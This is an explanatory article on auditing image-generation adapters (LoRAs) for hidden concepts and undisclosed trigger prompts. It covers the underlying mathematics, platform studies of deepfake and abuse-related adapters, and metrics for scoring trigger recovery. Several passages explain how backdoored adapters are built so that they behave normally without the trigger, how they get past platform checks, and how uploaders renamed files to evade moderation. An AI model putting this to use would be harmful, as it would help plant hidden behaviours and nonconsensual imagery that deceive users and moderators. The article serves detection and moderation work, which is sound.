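# Auditing image-generation adapters for hidden concepts and their trigger prompts

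## What is an image-generation adapter, and how can a prompt switch on a hidden concept?

A text-to-image model turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Anyone can download some of these models, including Stable Diffusion, but the files run to gigabytes and few people could afford to train one. An adapter is a much smaller file that modifies such a model, called the base model. A hobbyist can train an adapter on a few dozen pictures of a person, a cartoon character or a painting style, and anyone who loads it alongside the base model can then generate pictures of that subject or in that style. *What Lurks Within?* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that a typical adapter for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old base model still widely used in research, is about 25 megabytes, compared with about 5 gigabytes for the full model.

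Many adapters produce their subject only when the prompt contains a particular word, called the trigger. Uploaders normally list the trigger next to the download link. An uploader who omits it and misdescribes the file can publish an adapter whose real purpose hardly shows in ordinary use. Auditing such an adapter means finding out what its creator trained it to produce, called the hidden concept, without having the training images or the trigger.

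### How a prompt steers the picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which means that it makes pictures by removing noise. In training, a program takes a real picture $x_0$ and mixes random noise $\epsilon$ into it:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number $t$ rises. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.25$, the mixture is 0.5 times the picture plus 0.87 times the noise. A neural network receives the mixture and estimates the noise in it, and training reduces the squared difference between the estimate and the actual noise. The network could estimate the clean picture instead, but *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) reports worse samples from early experiments with that target. To generate a picture, the software starts from pure noise and runs the network a few dozen times, each time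 removing part of the estimated noise.

In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) made denoising take much less computation by doing it in a compressed space. An encoder first shrinks the picture by some factor along each side, and after denoising, a decoder turns the result back into pixels in one pass. With a factor of 8, a 512 by 512 pixel picture becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions.

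Separately, a tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list, and a text encoder turns each token into a vector (768 numbers long in Stable Diffusion 1.5). The vector also depends on the token's context, so the network receives different numbers for "woman" at the start of a prompt than for "woman" after another word.

Text and picture meet in the cross-attention layers. Rombach and colleagues write the operation as

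$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where matrices from training compute the queries $Q$ from the half-finished picture, and the keys $K$ and values $V$ from the text vectors. Each position in the picture has a query and each token has a key and a value. The layer compares a position's query with every key, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and gives the position the weighted average of the values. A token's key therefore governs where in the picture the token has influence, and its value governs what it contributes there. The queries change at every denoising step, because the picture does. The inputs to the keys and values depend on the prompt alone, and anyone with the text encoder can compute them without generating a picture.

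### What the adapter adds

Ordinary fine-tuning would change all the matrices in the network. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, who were working on language models, froze them instead and trained a small correction beside each one they wanted to change. If $W_0$ is a frozen matrix and $z$ its input, the layer now computes

$$h = W_0 z + BAz$$

The matrix $A$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers, where $r$ is the rank, and $B$ expands them to the size of the output. The method is called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, and people commonly call the adapter files LoRAs too.

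In the first cross-attention block of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the value matrix $W_0$ turns 768 numbers of text into 320 numbers for the picture, so it holds 768 × 320 = 245,760 numbers. At rank 8, $A$ holds 6,144 numbers and $B$ holds 2,560, for a total of 8,704, or 3.5% of the original. Higher ranks reduce storage less. Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, trained their test adapters at rank 128, where the same layer needs 139,264 numbers, more than half as many as storing the whole change.

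Hu and colleagues start $A$ at random values and $B$ at zero. The product $BA$ is therefore zero, so the adapted model starts training as an exact copy of the base model, and any effect $BA$ has afterward comes from training. Because the correction is simply added to the base weights, software can quickly add, remove or swap it. This lets an auditor run the same prompt from the same starting noise with and without the adapter.

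Creators adapt different base models and correct different matrices within them. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) collected 63,288 image adapters from one large hosting platform for *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, a UK AI Security Institute study on screening for child sexual abuse material. Among adapters whose files showed which layers they altered, 64% changed attention layers together with feed-forward or projection layers, 13% changed only attention layers, and 21% changed only feed-forward or projection layers. The most common rank was 16, at 47%.

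Of the adapters, 69% were for the FLUX family of base models, 19% for SDXL, and only 4% for Stable Diffusion 1.5. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) introduced a successor to Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a denoising network three times as large and a second text encoder. This mix makes the research harder to apply, because Qiu and colleagues, for example, tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL and make no claim about the transformer type of network that FLUX uses. The separation described above, with queries from the picture and keys and values from the text, is also that of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL.

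### Which inputs set the change off, and what it writes

Nobody can read a face off the numbers in $BA$. The singular value decomposition makes them somewhat more legible: it takes any matrix apart into pieces, each of which pairs one input direction with one output direction. A toy layer with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show it. Let

$$BA = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4 \\ 0.4 & -0.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

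The inputs $v_1 = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ and $v_2 = (0.8,\ -0.6)$ each have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The matrix turns $v_1$ into $(5,\ 0)$ and $v_2$ into $(0,\ 0.5)$. No input of length 1 produces a longer output than $v_1$ or a shorter one than $v_2$. The matrix's right singular vectors are $v_1$ and $v_2$, its left singular vectors are the output directions $u_1 = (1,\ 0)$ and $u_2 = (0,\ 1)$, and its singular values are the output lengths, 5 and 0.5.

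Any other input is a blend of the two. The input $(1,\ 0)$ overlaps with $v_1$ by 0.6 and with $v_2$ by 0.8, and the squared length of the response is

$$5^2 \times 0.6^2 + 0.5^2 \times 0.8^2 = 9 + 0.16 = 9.16$$

Almost all of it comes through the first direction, even though the input lies closer to the second. The sum for a real layer works the same way but has more terms. Each term is the square of the input's overlap with a direction, multiplied by the square of that direction's singular value.

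A rank-8 correction has at most eight such pairs. The input space of the value matrix above has 768 dimensions, so at least 760 are left over, and the adapter does not change the layer's output for a text vector that lies entirely within them. This is the main reason an adapted model can look unchanged on most prompts. Real text vectors are seldom exactly perpendicular to all eight input directions, so the adapter usually changes the output at least slightly.

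Africa and colleagues reduce the idea to its simplest case, a correction with a single pair:

$$BA = \gamma\, w a^\top, \qquad BAx = \gamma\,(a^\top x)\,w$$

The cue $a$ determines how strongly the correction acts on an input $x$, and $w$ is what the correction adds to the network. The right singular vectors therefore relate to when the adapter acts, and the left singular vectors relate to what it adds. If two people trained adapters on the same face with different triggers, this model would predict different right singular vectors and similar left ones. Real adapters are more complicated, with several directions in each layer and many layers. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 cross-attention value matrices alone, with 12,480 outputs in total.

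Training also treats the two sides unequally, at least at the outset. Africa and colleagues work out the first step. Suppose the error gradient for the full matrix is $wa^\top$ and the learning rate is $\eta$. With $B$ at zero and $A$ at its random starting value $A_0$, the correction after one step is

$$-\eta\, w\,(A_0^\top A_0\, a)^\top$$

The output direction $w$ is preserved, since the minus sign does not change the line it lies on, but the random matrix has distorted the cue $a$. Later training steps also change $A$, so this result covers only the beginning of training, but it gives some reason to expect that the hidden concept will be easier to recover cleanly than its trigger.

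### How captions tie a subject to a word

The usual approach comes from *DreamBooth* (2022), which teaches a model one particular subject, such as somebody's dog, from three to five photographs. Each photograph gets a caption of the form "a [V] dog", where [V] is an identifier that the model has no strong associations with. *Few-shot multi-token DreamBooth with LoRa for style-consistent character generation* (2025) explains pairing the identifier with the class word "dog" as a way to draw on what the model has already learned about dogs, so that training only has to supply what sets this dog apart.

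A common word makes a poor identifier because the model would first have to unlearn the word's old meaning. Random characters may not be any better, because the tokenizer may split them into single letters and other common fragments, which have strong associations of their own, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). *DreamBooth* therefore looks for rare entries in the tokenizer's list and converts them back into text. *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2022) counted how often each of the 49,408 tokens appeared in 200,000 captions from a public dataset and chose one that appeared only about five to ten times.

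Hobbyists mostly skip the counting and copy a string that worked for others, such as "ohwx" or "sks". "sks" became well known through the first public implementation of the method, according to *An Improved Method for Personalizing Diffusion Models* (2024); the original team had released no code. But SKS is also the name of a Soviet rifle, and *Direct Consistency Optimization for Robust Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) dropped the identifier from its captions because it brought in unwanted meaning.

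If every training caption contains "dog", the model may start to draw this one dog whenever a prompt asks for a dog. *DreamBooth* counters this by adding a second term to the training loss, called prior preservation, which rewards the model for still producing varied dogs when the prompt is just "a dog".

### One invented adapter, from training to use

Suppose a man has thirty photographs of a woman and wants to make an adapter that can put her face into any scene, then host it on a public site. She is not a public figure and has not agreed to this. He chooses a random string, zq4vhn, as the trigger. Most of the photographs show her beside a window, so he names the adapter "Window Light" and describes it as a lighting effect for portraits.

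His captions follow the pattern that Qiu and colleagues used for their own test adapters. Each one opens with the trigger and a class word, uses the trigger exactly once, and describes whatever varies from picture to picture in 20 to 45 words. One might read, "zq4vhn woman in a grey wool coat, upper-body shot from the left, looking away from the camera, brick wall behind her, overcast daylight, one hand in her pocket". The caption names the coat and the wall but doesn't describe the face. The only words that accompany the face in all thirty captions are "zq4vhn" and "woman".

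Training then repeats one operation a few thousand times. The program picks a photograph, compresses it, adds noise and has the adapted network estimate that noise with the caption as its prompt. At first the estimate is the same as the base model's, which leans towards a generic woman in a grey coat. Some of the error is specific to one photograph, but the difference between a generic face and hers is present in all of them, so every step adjusts $A$ and $B$ to reduce it. For this reason, Qiu and colleagues assume that the main subject leaves its mark in the leading singular directions. The assumption is reasonable, but the window light is nearly as constant as the face and will leave a mark too, a by-product of training called a collateral change.

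When the creator later types "zq4vhn woman on a beach", the tokenizer splits "zq4vhn" into fragments, and the text encoder produces vectors for those fragments and for the words that follow. In many layers, these vectors overlap strongly with the leading right singular vectors of the corrections. The corrections then add their output directions to the keys and values, attention carries the result to positions in the picture, and her face forms over the denoising steps. Yuan and colleagues found that the prompt has most of its influence in the early steps and much less towards the end.

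The generating software adds a boost of its own. It normally runs the network twice per step, with the prompt and with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference by a factor $\eta$ greater than 1:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{empty}} + \eta\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{empty}})$$

If the adapter shifts both estimates by $c$, and the trigger shifts the prompted estimate by a further $s$, the combined estimate moves by $c + \eta s$. Setting $\eta$ to 7 therefore multiplies the trigger's shift by seven but leaves the shared shift unchanged.

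A moderator who tries the prompt "a woman reading by a window" gets a softly lit portrait that matches the description. The face may look slightly more like the real woman's, because "woman" appeared in every caption and the creator did not use prior preservation. Someone who had never seen her would have no reason to notice the resemblance.

### Ordinary triggers, undisclosed triggers and backdoors

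The trigger in "Window Light" is undisclosed only because its creator left "use zq4vhn woman" off the download page. Including that line would not have changed the file. Analysis of the weights can therefore at best show what an adapter produces and what triggers it. An auditor has to check the listing to learn whether the uploader disclosed this. Yuan and colleagues describe listings on sharing sites as often incomplete or misleading, with trigger words missing or obscured.

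A backdoor takes deliberate extra work. To turn "Window Light" into one, the creator would add several hundred portraits of other women with captions that lack the trigger, so that the adapter behaves normally unless the prompt contains it. Africa and colleagues built 60 such adapters for a test, using harmless material. The apparent age of the person depended on the phrase "sks person", and pictures of an innocuous class kept the rest of the behaviour normal. They also cite attacks that use everyday words as triggers, which a search for odd-looking strings would miss. Adding pictures without the trigger is close to prior preservation, which a dog owner can use for the legitimate purpose of stopping an adapter from making every dog look like his own, so traces of the technique in a file are weak evidence of bad intent.

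Guessing the trigger in the invented case is impractical. There are $36^6$, or about 2.2 billion, strings of six letters and digits, and trying them all at one picture a second would take 69 years. However, the auditor does not need the exact string, because the correction depends only on the text vectors. The vectors of a quite different text may overlap with the same right singular directions strongly enough to bring out the face. Any prompt that does this is a carrier prompt. The overlap takes little compute to measure, because the text vectors that enter the key and value matrices are available before the first denoising step. A search can therefore rank many candidate prompts by overlap without generating any pictures.

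## Who hides concepts in adapters, and what do the files disclose?

An auditor has to search for a carrier prompt only when the trigger has not been disclosed. The most common reason for the omission may be carelessness. Yuan and colleagues believe that most people who publish problem adapters do so unknowingly or negligently, although they give no count. Other uploaders omit the trigger because the hosting site would delete the file if its moderators knew what it produced. An attacker might omit it to harm the people who download the adapter. A company that keeps its adapter private has no download page on which to list the trigger.

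### Real people, characters and sexual content

Most of the evidence on scale comes from CivitAI, a site for sharing image models. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) covers the records of 221,304 adapters on the site. Of these, 33,804, or 15%, carried the site's "person of interest" flag, which marks a model of an identifiable person. Wagner and Cetinic cleaned up the file names, undoing disguised spellings, and had three language models guess each person's name, country and gender. They kept an entry only if at least two of the three models agreed on the name and country and all three agreed on the gender. That left 8,243 individuals. Actors were the largest group among both women and men, and adult performers were the second largest among women. The method can only identify people with a public record, so it would not count a private individual like the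 woman in "Window Light".

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted models on the same site at about the same time, but under a different label. They found 34,439 models that their creators had tagged "Celebrity", with 14.9 million downloads in total. The two totals presumably cover many of the same files, so adding them would count those files twice. Just 2,804 accounts had uploaded all the tagged models, and one had uploaded 975. Some of the people depicted were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Hawkins and colleagues also reviewed 15,349 Stable Diffusion and FLUX models by hand, on CivitAI and on Hugging Face, a general repository for AI models. They judged about 2,080 of them to be deepfake models, 96% of which depicted women.

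Both studies count only adapters labelled as depicting a real person. Neither would include a disguised adapter such as "Window Light", so the figures indicate the demand for adapters of real people, not how many adapters are disguised.

What uploaders disguise seems to depend on what the host forbids. Until May 2025, CivitAI prohibited suggestive pictures of real people on the site but allowed adapters that could produce them. An uploader could name the person openly as long as the preview pictures weren't suggestive. Of the 34,439 models, 4,998 had the tag "sexy", but only 77 had "nude" and 46 had "nsfw". Hawkins and colleagues suspect that some uploaders concealed a sexual purpose to stay within the rules. That would explain these counts, but they would also make sense if many uploaders had no such purpose. The tags are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

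Then CivitAI banned all adapters of real people, citing payment processors and new legislation, as reported in 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. A real person's name on a file was now a reason to delete it. By July 2025, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users had copied more than 5,000 of the banned files to Hugging Face under titles such as "LORA" and "Test model", so searching the site for a celebrity's name would not find them. This is the best-documented case of people deliberately hiding what adapters produce, and they did it without manipulating the weights.

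The people behind the archive built a separate website as an index so that others could still find the files. A visitor can enter an adapter's old name, its old CivitAI link or its SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint computed from the file's exact contents. The index then shows what the adapter is, with sample pictures and links to the copies. 404 Media used it to identify disguised files from a list of deleted models that Wagner and Cetinic had supplied. A moderator could also compute the hash of a suspicious upload, look it up, and learn the hidden concept without generating a picture. This works only for exact copies of known files, because any change to a file changes its hash.

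Some uploaders are open about what their adapters are for. About a year later, *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, an investigation by the AI news outlet Transformer, found one account with more than a dozen adapters meant for making nude pictures of political figures. The file names referred to a base model that people use mainly for pornography.

Some creators make adapters on request. CivitAI users can post requests for content, called "bounties". Researchers at Stanford and Indiana universities found that 86% of the bounties for deepfakes involved adapters, according to Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in*. A creator who fills a bounty can give the customer the trigger privately and leave it out of any public listing.

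There is much less evidence that uploaders hide copyrighted characters. Half of the models in Wagner and Cetinic's data had the tag "character", which covers original creations as well as other people's. Yuan and colleagues collected 516 cartoon, video-game and film adapters for a test by searching for tags, so many creators advertise the source of their characters. The paper also cites community discussions of takedown requests to CivitAI, including one that may have come from the games publisher Square Enix, but these are hearsay. A creator who expected such a request would have a reason to rename the file, as the deepfake archivists did, but nobody seems to have counted how many do.

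Listings matter less where people share adapters privately. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari et al., 2026), a study involving the child-protection organisation Thorn, reports that offenders train models to depict particular children and that adapter files are easy to exchange because they are small. Such a file may have no title or description. The number in circulation is unknown. The US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation received 67,000 reports of AI-generated abuse material in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023, but these reports concern the material, not adapters. CivitAI has said that it blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for such material, a figure that includes only the attempts it recognised.

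### Backdoors that harm the adapter's own users

The creator of "Window Light" and anyone he gives the trigger to want the same thing from the file, but a backdoor attacker's interests differ from those of the people who download his. He offers an attractive adapter, such as a well-made one for a popular character, and hides in it a second behaviour that they did not ask for. It might insert a political figure into heroic scenes, or a product into unrelated pictures. The listing could be truthful about the character, so a moderator who checked only that the adapter worked as described would approve it.

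*When LoRA Betrays* (2026) showed that an attacker with few resources could train an adapter that produced the attacker's chosen image in 99.8% of attempts with the trigger and otherwise behaved like a clean adapter. *Customization under Fire* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that poisoned adapters could get past the checks on CivitAI and a similar site, LibLib, and keep their hidden function through more than five rounds of merging with other models.

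In both cases the researchers made the malicious adapters themselves. Neither paper documents an adapter that somebody else released to harm its users, and neither do the two studies of CivitAI, the UK AI Security Institute's survey or the press investigations. This is only mildly reassuring, because a successful attack could easily go unnoticed. According to Chen and colleagues, the platforms check preview pictures and text but not the weights. A user who got one strange picture would probably blame the model's ordinary unreliability and try again.

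### Two meanings of "proprietary"

Discussions of adapters use "proprietary" in two senses. Yuan and colleagues apply it to the training material. If a fan trains an adapter on a film studio's drawings, the content is proprietary because the studio owns it, even if the fan posts the adapter online for anyone to download and examine. In the other sense, the adapter itself is closed to inspection because its owner keeps the weights on a private server and gives users only the generated images.

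A furniture maker might train an adapter on photographs of its own unreleased chairs and let customers use it through a web page. Nobody else has a claim to the photographs, but an outside auditor cannot examine the weights. With the fan's adapter, the auditor can examine everything in the file, and the dispute is about whether the fan was entitled to make it. A studio that suspects a closed service of using its drawings faces both a dispute over rights and weights it cannot examine. It can enter prompts and study the resulting images, but it cannot compute which text vectors overlap with the singular directions or compare the adapted network's internals with the base model's.

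A hosting platform is in a better position because it holds the file. Qiu and colleagues assume a moderator in this position, with white-box access to the adapter and its base model but no training data, no reliable description and no list of suspects. In their setting, the uploader may omit or obscure the description, the trigger and the example pictures.

Wagner and Cetinic describe the datasets behind adapters as mostly undisclosed. Creators can have good reasons to keep them private, such as having trained an adapter on family photographs or a client's designs. A missing dataset is therefore poor evidence of bad intent, although having it would usually be the quickest way to determine what the adapter learned.

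### Reading the listing and the file header

An auditor should first read what the uploader and the training software wrote down. The listing, or model card, typically has a title, a description, tags, sample pictures and the name of the base model. Africa and colleagues surveyed 63,288 adapters and could identify the family of the base model from the model card in 98% of cases. The base model matters because an auditor who loads the adapter onto the wrong one may see no sign of the hidden concept.

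Adapters commonly come in a format called safetensors, which opens with a header listing the matrices in the file and their dimensions. The software that loads the adapter depends on that list, so an uploader cannot change it arbitrarily without breaking the file. The header can also hold free text, where the training program may record its settings, the number of training pictures, their captions and the trigger. The adapter works just as well if this text is false or missing.

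In the "Window Light" example, if the training program kept a tally of caption words, the auditor would see "zq4vhn" in all thirty captions and "brick wall" in perhaps two. Typing "zq4vhn woman" would repeatedly produce the same face, so the auditor would not need to search for the trigger. The tally would also fit the listing badly, since a lighting effect does not obviously require the word "woman" in every caption. An honest photographer who had only portraits of women to train on would leave the same record, so the mismatch is a reason to test the adapter rather than to delete it. But a creator could delete the free text in the header, or replace it with something about lamps, without changing the weights, so the header exposes only creators who did not know about it or did not care.

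Many creators evidently fall into that group. Wagner and Cetinic examined the 40,000 most downloaded models on CivitAI and recovered enough caption text from about 11,000 of them to identify the program that wrote the captions. Most of these programs used the vocabulary of Danbooru, an anime picture site with many sexually explicit tags. About half of the models with recoverable captions had at least one tag from Danbooru's "sex" category, and roughly 5.6% had keywords that usually refer to sexualised depictions of minors.

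A moderator would want to know about such tags, but they don't prove what the creator intended. Creators commonly let software write the captions, and it can mislabel a picture. The same vocabulary turned up in 42.6% of the models of real people, although it wasn't designed for photographs of them. The tags are evidence of what a program detected in the training pictures, and the creator may never have read them.

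Triggers are harder to find in listings. Yuan and colleagues collected the listing data for 100,200 CivitAI adapters and found that most named no trigger. Some gave only a stock string such as "ohwx" or "sks". An auditor will therefore often start without a trigger, but a missing trigger doesn't necessarily mean the uploader meant to conceal one. An adapter for a painting style may work on any prompt, and a creator may mention the trigger in the description but leave the trigger field empty.

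File headers may be more helpful. Africa and colleagues found that how much a header contained depended largely on the training program. One popular program, which produced 21% of the adapters in the survey, wrote detailed headers with the learning rate, information about the pictures, and counts of captions and trigger words. Another, which produced 45%, recorded little more than the base model, the length of training and a single trigger token. Up to two thirds of the files may therefore contain a string worth trying as a prompt. The remaining third came from a mix of programs whose headers varied in detail.

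Africa and colleagues also used the detailed headers to look for adapters trained the way a simple backdoor would require. Of the 13,224 training recipes in these headers, 12.4% included a rare trigger, meaning a stock string like "sks" or a mixture of letters and digits. Only 1.6% used prior preservation or similar regularisation, and 22 adapters (0.2%) had both.

Even those 22 may all be innocent. If creators chose rare triggers and regularisation independently of each other, the expected number with both would be

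$$13{,}224 \times 0.124 \times 0.016 \approx 26$$

so the combination is, if anything, slightly rarer than coincidence would make it. It is also the standard *DreamBooth* recipe. Somebody would have to test the 22 adapters to learn whether any of them conceals anything, and the survey reports no such test.

The figure is not a reliable upper limit either. The other 50,064 adapters in the survey had no detailed training recipe, so their creators may have trained them in any way. Applying 0.2% to the whole sample would assume that people who plant backdoors are as likely as everyone else to leave a full account of their training in the file, when they have the strongest reason to remove it. The count would also miss triggers that are everyday words, and adapters shared only privately, because Africa and colleagues took their sample from a hosting platform.

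Platforms still have a strong incentive to rely on this information. CivitAI users trained 868,069 adapters in a single month, according to a case study by the computing company Runpod that Chen and colleagues cite. Generating one test picture for each, at one a second, would occupy a machine for about ten days, while software can read all the headers in far less time. If the free text is gone, an auditor can still work out the adapter's rank and which layers it changes from the dimensions of its matrices, but has to study the weights or run the model to learn what the adapter produces.

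## What counts as finding the trigger, and how is success measured?

Suppose the free text in the header of "Window Light" is gone and the listing describes only a lighting effect. By studying the weights or running the model, an auditor might recover the string "zq4vhn". He might instead find another prompt that produces the woman's face, confirm that the adapter learned this particular woman, or flag the adapter as belonging to a broad category, such as sexual content. Strictly speaking, only "zq4vhn" is the trigger. The other results can be just as useful, but they support different conclusions and require different access.

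### Four results an audit can produce

The exact trigger is a string in the training captions, so the best evidence for it is the captions themselves or an unaltered file header. The weights also hold some trace of it. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (Wu, Zhang and Wu, 2024) reports that an investigator with both the adapter and its base model can recover part of the caption text by comparing the first few trained projection layers before and after fine-tuning. Pictures alone cannot confirm an exact trigger. If an auditor typed "zq4vhn" by luck and saw the hidden person's face, the picture would not show whether that string was in the captions, because other prompts might produce the face too.

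A carrier prompt shows that the adapted model can produce the concept on demand, and it produces images a reviewer can inspect. The auditor should also run the prompt on the base model, because that model may already draw a famous actor from his name without any adapter. An efficient search for a carrier prompt uses the weights, but a user of a closed service might find one by chance.

Yuan and colleagues built a test that gives a yes or no on whether an adapter has learned a named concept. It needs the adapter, the base model, about ten pictures of the suspected concept and a hundred or so pictures of things the adapter presumably did not learn. It needs no trigger and generates no finished picture. A "yes" means that fine-tuning changed how the network denoises pictures of the suspected concept, compared with how it denoises the unrelated ones. The auditor has to suspect the concept beforehand.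 The test is also less reliable for concepts closely related to the one the adapter learned. Many of its errors involved characters from the same film or series, or different concepts by the same creator.

A category flag puts the adapter into a broad group. Once someone has trained a classifier on labelled adapters for the same base model, Africa and colleagues need only the adapter file to produce a flag. Suriyakumar and colleagues also need the base model, because they run the adapted network on random noise. They test whether the creator trained the adapter directly on material from the category, which excludes adapters that become harmful only when combined with another. A flag doesn't identify anyone or supply a prompt, but it may still be the right result to aim for when generating a test picture could be a crime.

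### How long blind guessing would take

Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes its text encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. CLIP's tokenizer has a vocabulary of 49,408 tokens, so the number of three-token strings is

$$49{,}408^3 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14}$$

At one picture a second, a single machine would need about 3.8 million years to try each string once. That speed may be optimistic. The simplest procedure that Yuan and colleagues timed, which writes a caption, generates a picture from it and classifies the result, took about 75 seconds for ten pictures, or 7.5 seconds each. At that rate, the search would take about 29 million years, and one picture per string is hardly enough to tell whether a face was learned or appeared by chance.

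The count includes some token sequences that no typed text would produce, because the tokenizer would split the same letters differently. But a trigger may well be longer than three tokens, and each extra token multiplies the count by 49,408.

Guessing is more practical when the auditor has a list of candidates. At one picture per second, trying 10,000 famous names with ten pictures each would take about 28 hours per adapter. This might well expose an adapter that depicts a film star if its creator used the star's name as the trigger. It would not work for the woman in "Window Light" because she is not on any list.

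### Why many prompts can reveal one concept

The auditor can avoid most of this search, because any text whose vectors overlap strongly enough with the adapter's leading input directions will do.

Even ordinary base models draw similar pictures from very different prompts. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023) describes a program that adjusts a prompt until its CLIP text vector is close to the CLIP vector of a target picture. Stable Diffusion then makes new pictures from that prompt, although the program was never given an original prompt. *Prompting Hard or Hardly Prompting* (2023) tested this kind of search on 500 photographs, and one of the resulting prompts was "alps tux beautiful skiing else S after resort". This gives the model the main elements of a scene, though nobody would write it as a caption.

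Adapters show the same pattern. Qiu and colleagues searched for a prompt that would reveal a Brad Pitt adapter and found one containing "braddepitt" and several unrelated words. For an adapter trained on the trigger "watercolor painting", the search found the British spelling "watercolour" and several references to forests. The carrier prompt may therefore contain part of the trigger, a description of the concept or unrelated words, and the auditor cannot always tell which.

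An ordinary description of the target is sometimes enough to expose it. Yuan and colleagues had a captioning program describe pictures of the target and used the descriptions as prompts. When the trigger was unrelated to the concept, this exposed 60% of the celebrities and 84% of the cartoon characters. But it exposed only 6% of the celebrities with ordinary triggers, so auditors can't rely on it. Yuan and colleagues suspect that models memorise concepts more strongly when the trigger is odd.

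### When the exact string still matters

A platform could search its prompt logs for "zq4vhn" to find out who used "Window Light" to make pictures of the woman. It could not do this with a carrier prompt, because no user's log would contain a garbled string produced by an automatic search. The exact trigger might also lead to a forum post or private message in which the creator shared it. This works best when the trigger is unique, since a search for "sks" or "ohwx" would return many people using unrelated adapters. Searching the logs would also miss people who generate pictures on their own computers.

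The exact wording may also help recover training pictures. Wu and colleagues recovered about 20% of the training pictures in most of their experiments by exaggerating the difference between the fine-tuned model and its base. By default, they assumed the investigator had the training caption. A near-copy of a photograph is much more specific evidence than a new picture of the same person, so a rights holder might want the caption even after finding a good carrier prompt.

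### Target-concept discrepancy

To compare search methods, researchers need a number for how well a carrier prompt reveals the concept. Qiu and colleagues use target-concept discrepancy. CLIP's image encoder turns each picture into a vector, which they scale to length 1. Let $r_1, \dots, r_m$ be the vectors of reference pictures of the true concept, and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ those of pictures that the adapted model generates from the carrier prompt $p$. Then

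$$\bar\mu = \frac{\sum_j r_j}{\lVert \sum_j r_j \rVert}, \qquad \Delta(p) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i^\top \bar\mu$$

The vector $\bar\mu$ is the average direction of the references. Each product $y_i^\top\bar\mu$ is the cosine of the angle between a generated picture and that direction, so $\Delta$ is an average cosine distance, and lower is better. Qiu and colleagues use ten generated pictures and ten references. For yes-or-no decisions, they count a $\Delta$ of 0.3 or less as a match.

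Two-dimensional vectors are enough for an example. If the references are $(0.8,\ 0.6)$ and $(0.8,\ -0.6)$, their average direction is $(1,\ 0)$. If the generated pictures are $(0.96,\ 0.28)$ and $(0.6,\ 0.8)$, their cosines with it are 0.96 and 0.6, and

$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{0.96 + 0.6}{2} = 0.22$$

The prompt passes, although the second picture on its own would have scored 0.4 and failed. Each reference is also 0.2 away from the references' average, so a prompt that reproduced them exactly would score 0.2, not 0. The more a concept's pictures vary, the higher this minimum is. A fixed threshold of 0.3 is therefore harder to meet for a painting style that covers many subjects than for one face in similar portraits.

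Failures also score well below 1. In the main comparison, the four methods that had no information about the concept and did not use the adapter's weight directions averaged between 0.38 and 0.51. In practice, roughly the lower half of the scale matters, and 0.3 is not far below the scores of prompts that mostly missed.

### The benchmark behind the threshold

Qiu and colleagues assembled a benchmark of 164 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. They collected 48 from public platforms and trained the other 116 themselves. Those 116 cover 29 people, 19 real and 10 invented. For each person, they trained one adapter with a readable trigger and one with an opaque trigger on each base model. The two adapters for the same person and base model share their training pictures, settings and captions, apart from the trigger. All 48 public adapters count as having readable triggers, so 106 adapters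 in the benchmark have readable triggers and 58 have opaque ones.

The pairing is a good design because it isolates the effect of the trigger's wording. But the anime characters and painting styles all come from the public adapters, so the benchmark has no versions of them with opaque triggers. The real people are all public figures, each represented by 19 to 46 photographs from web searches. The base model may already have learned their faces and names.

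For each invented person, a language model wrote a description of the face, hair and distinctive features, and Qiu and colleagues generated 25 to 50 pictures from it. The invented people are the closest stand-in for a private individual because the base model doesn't already associate their names with their faces, so the 20 adapters that combine an invented person with an opaque trigger are the most like "Window Light".

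### What a score under 0.3 leaves open

CLIP learned from captions, so its vectors mostly reflect what a caption might mention. Separate photos of two dark-haired women, each beside a window, would have nearly the same caption, and the photos' CLIP vectors are likely to be close even if anyone who knew the women could tell them apart.

*Prompting Hard or Hardly Prompting* gives a rough idea of how high a general resemblance can score. Pictures generated from its recovered prompts had an average CLIP similarity of 0.77 to the target photographs, or a distance of 0.23. The comparison is inexact because that study compared pictures with single targets and may have used another version of CLIP. Still, its prompts would have passed by this calculation, even though they reproduced the contents of a scene, with no adapter and no particular person to identify.

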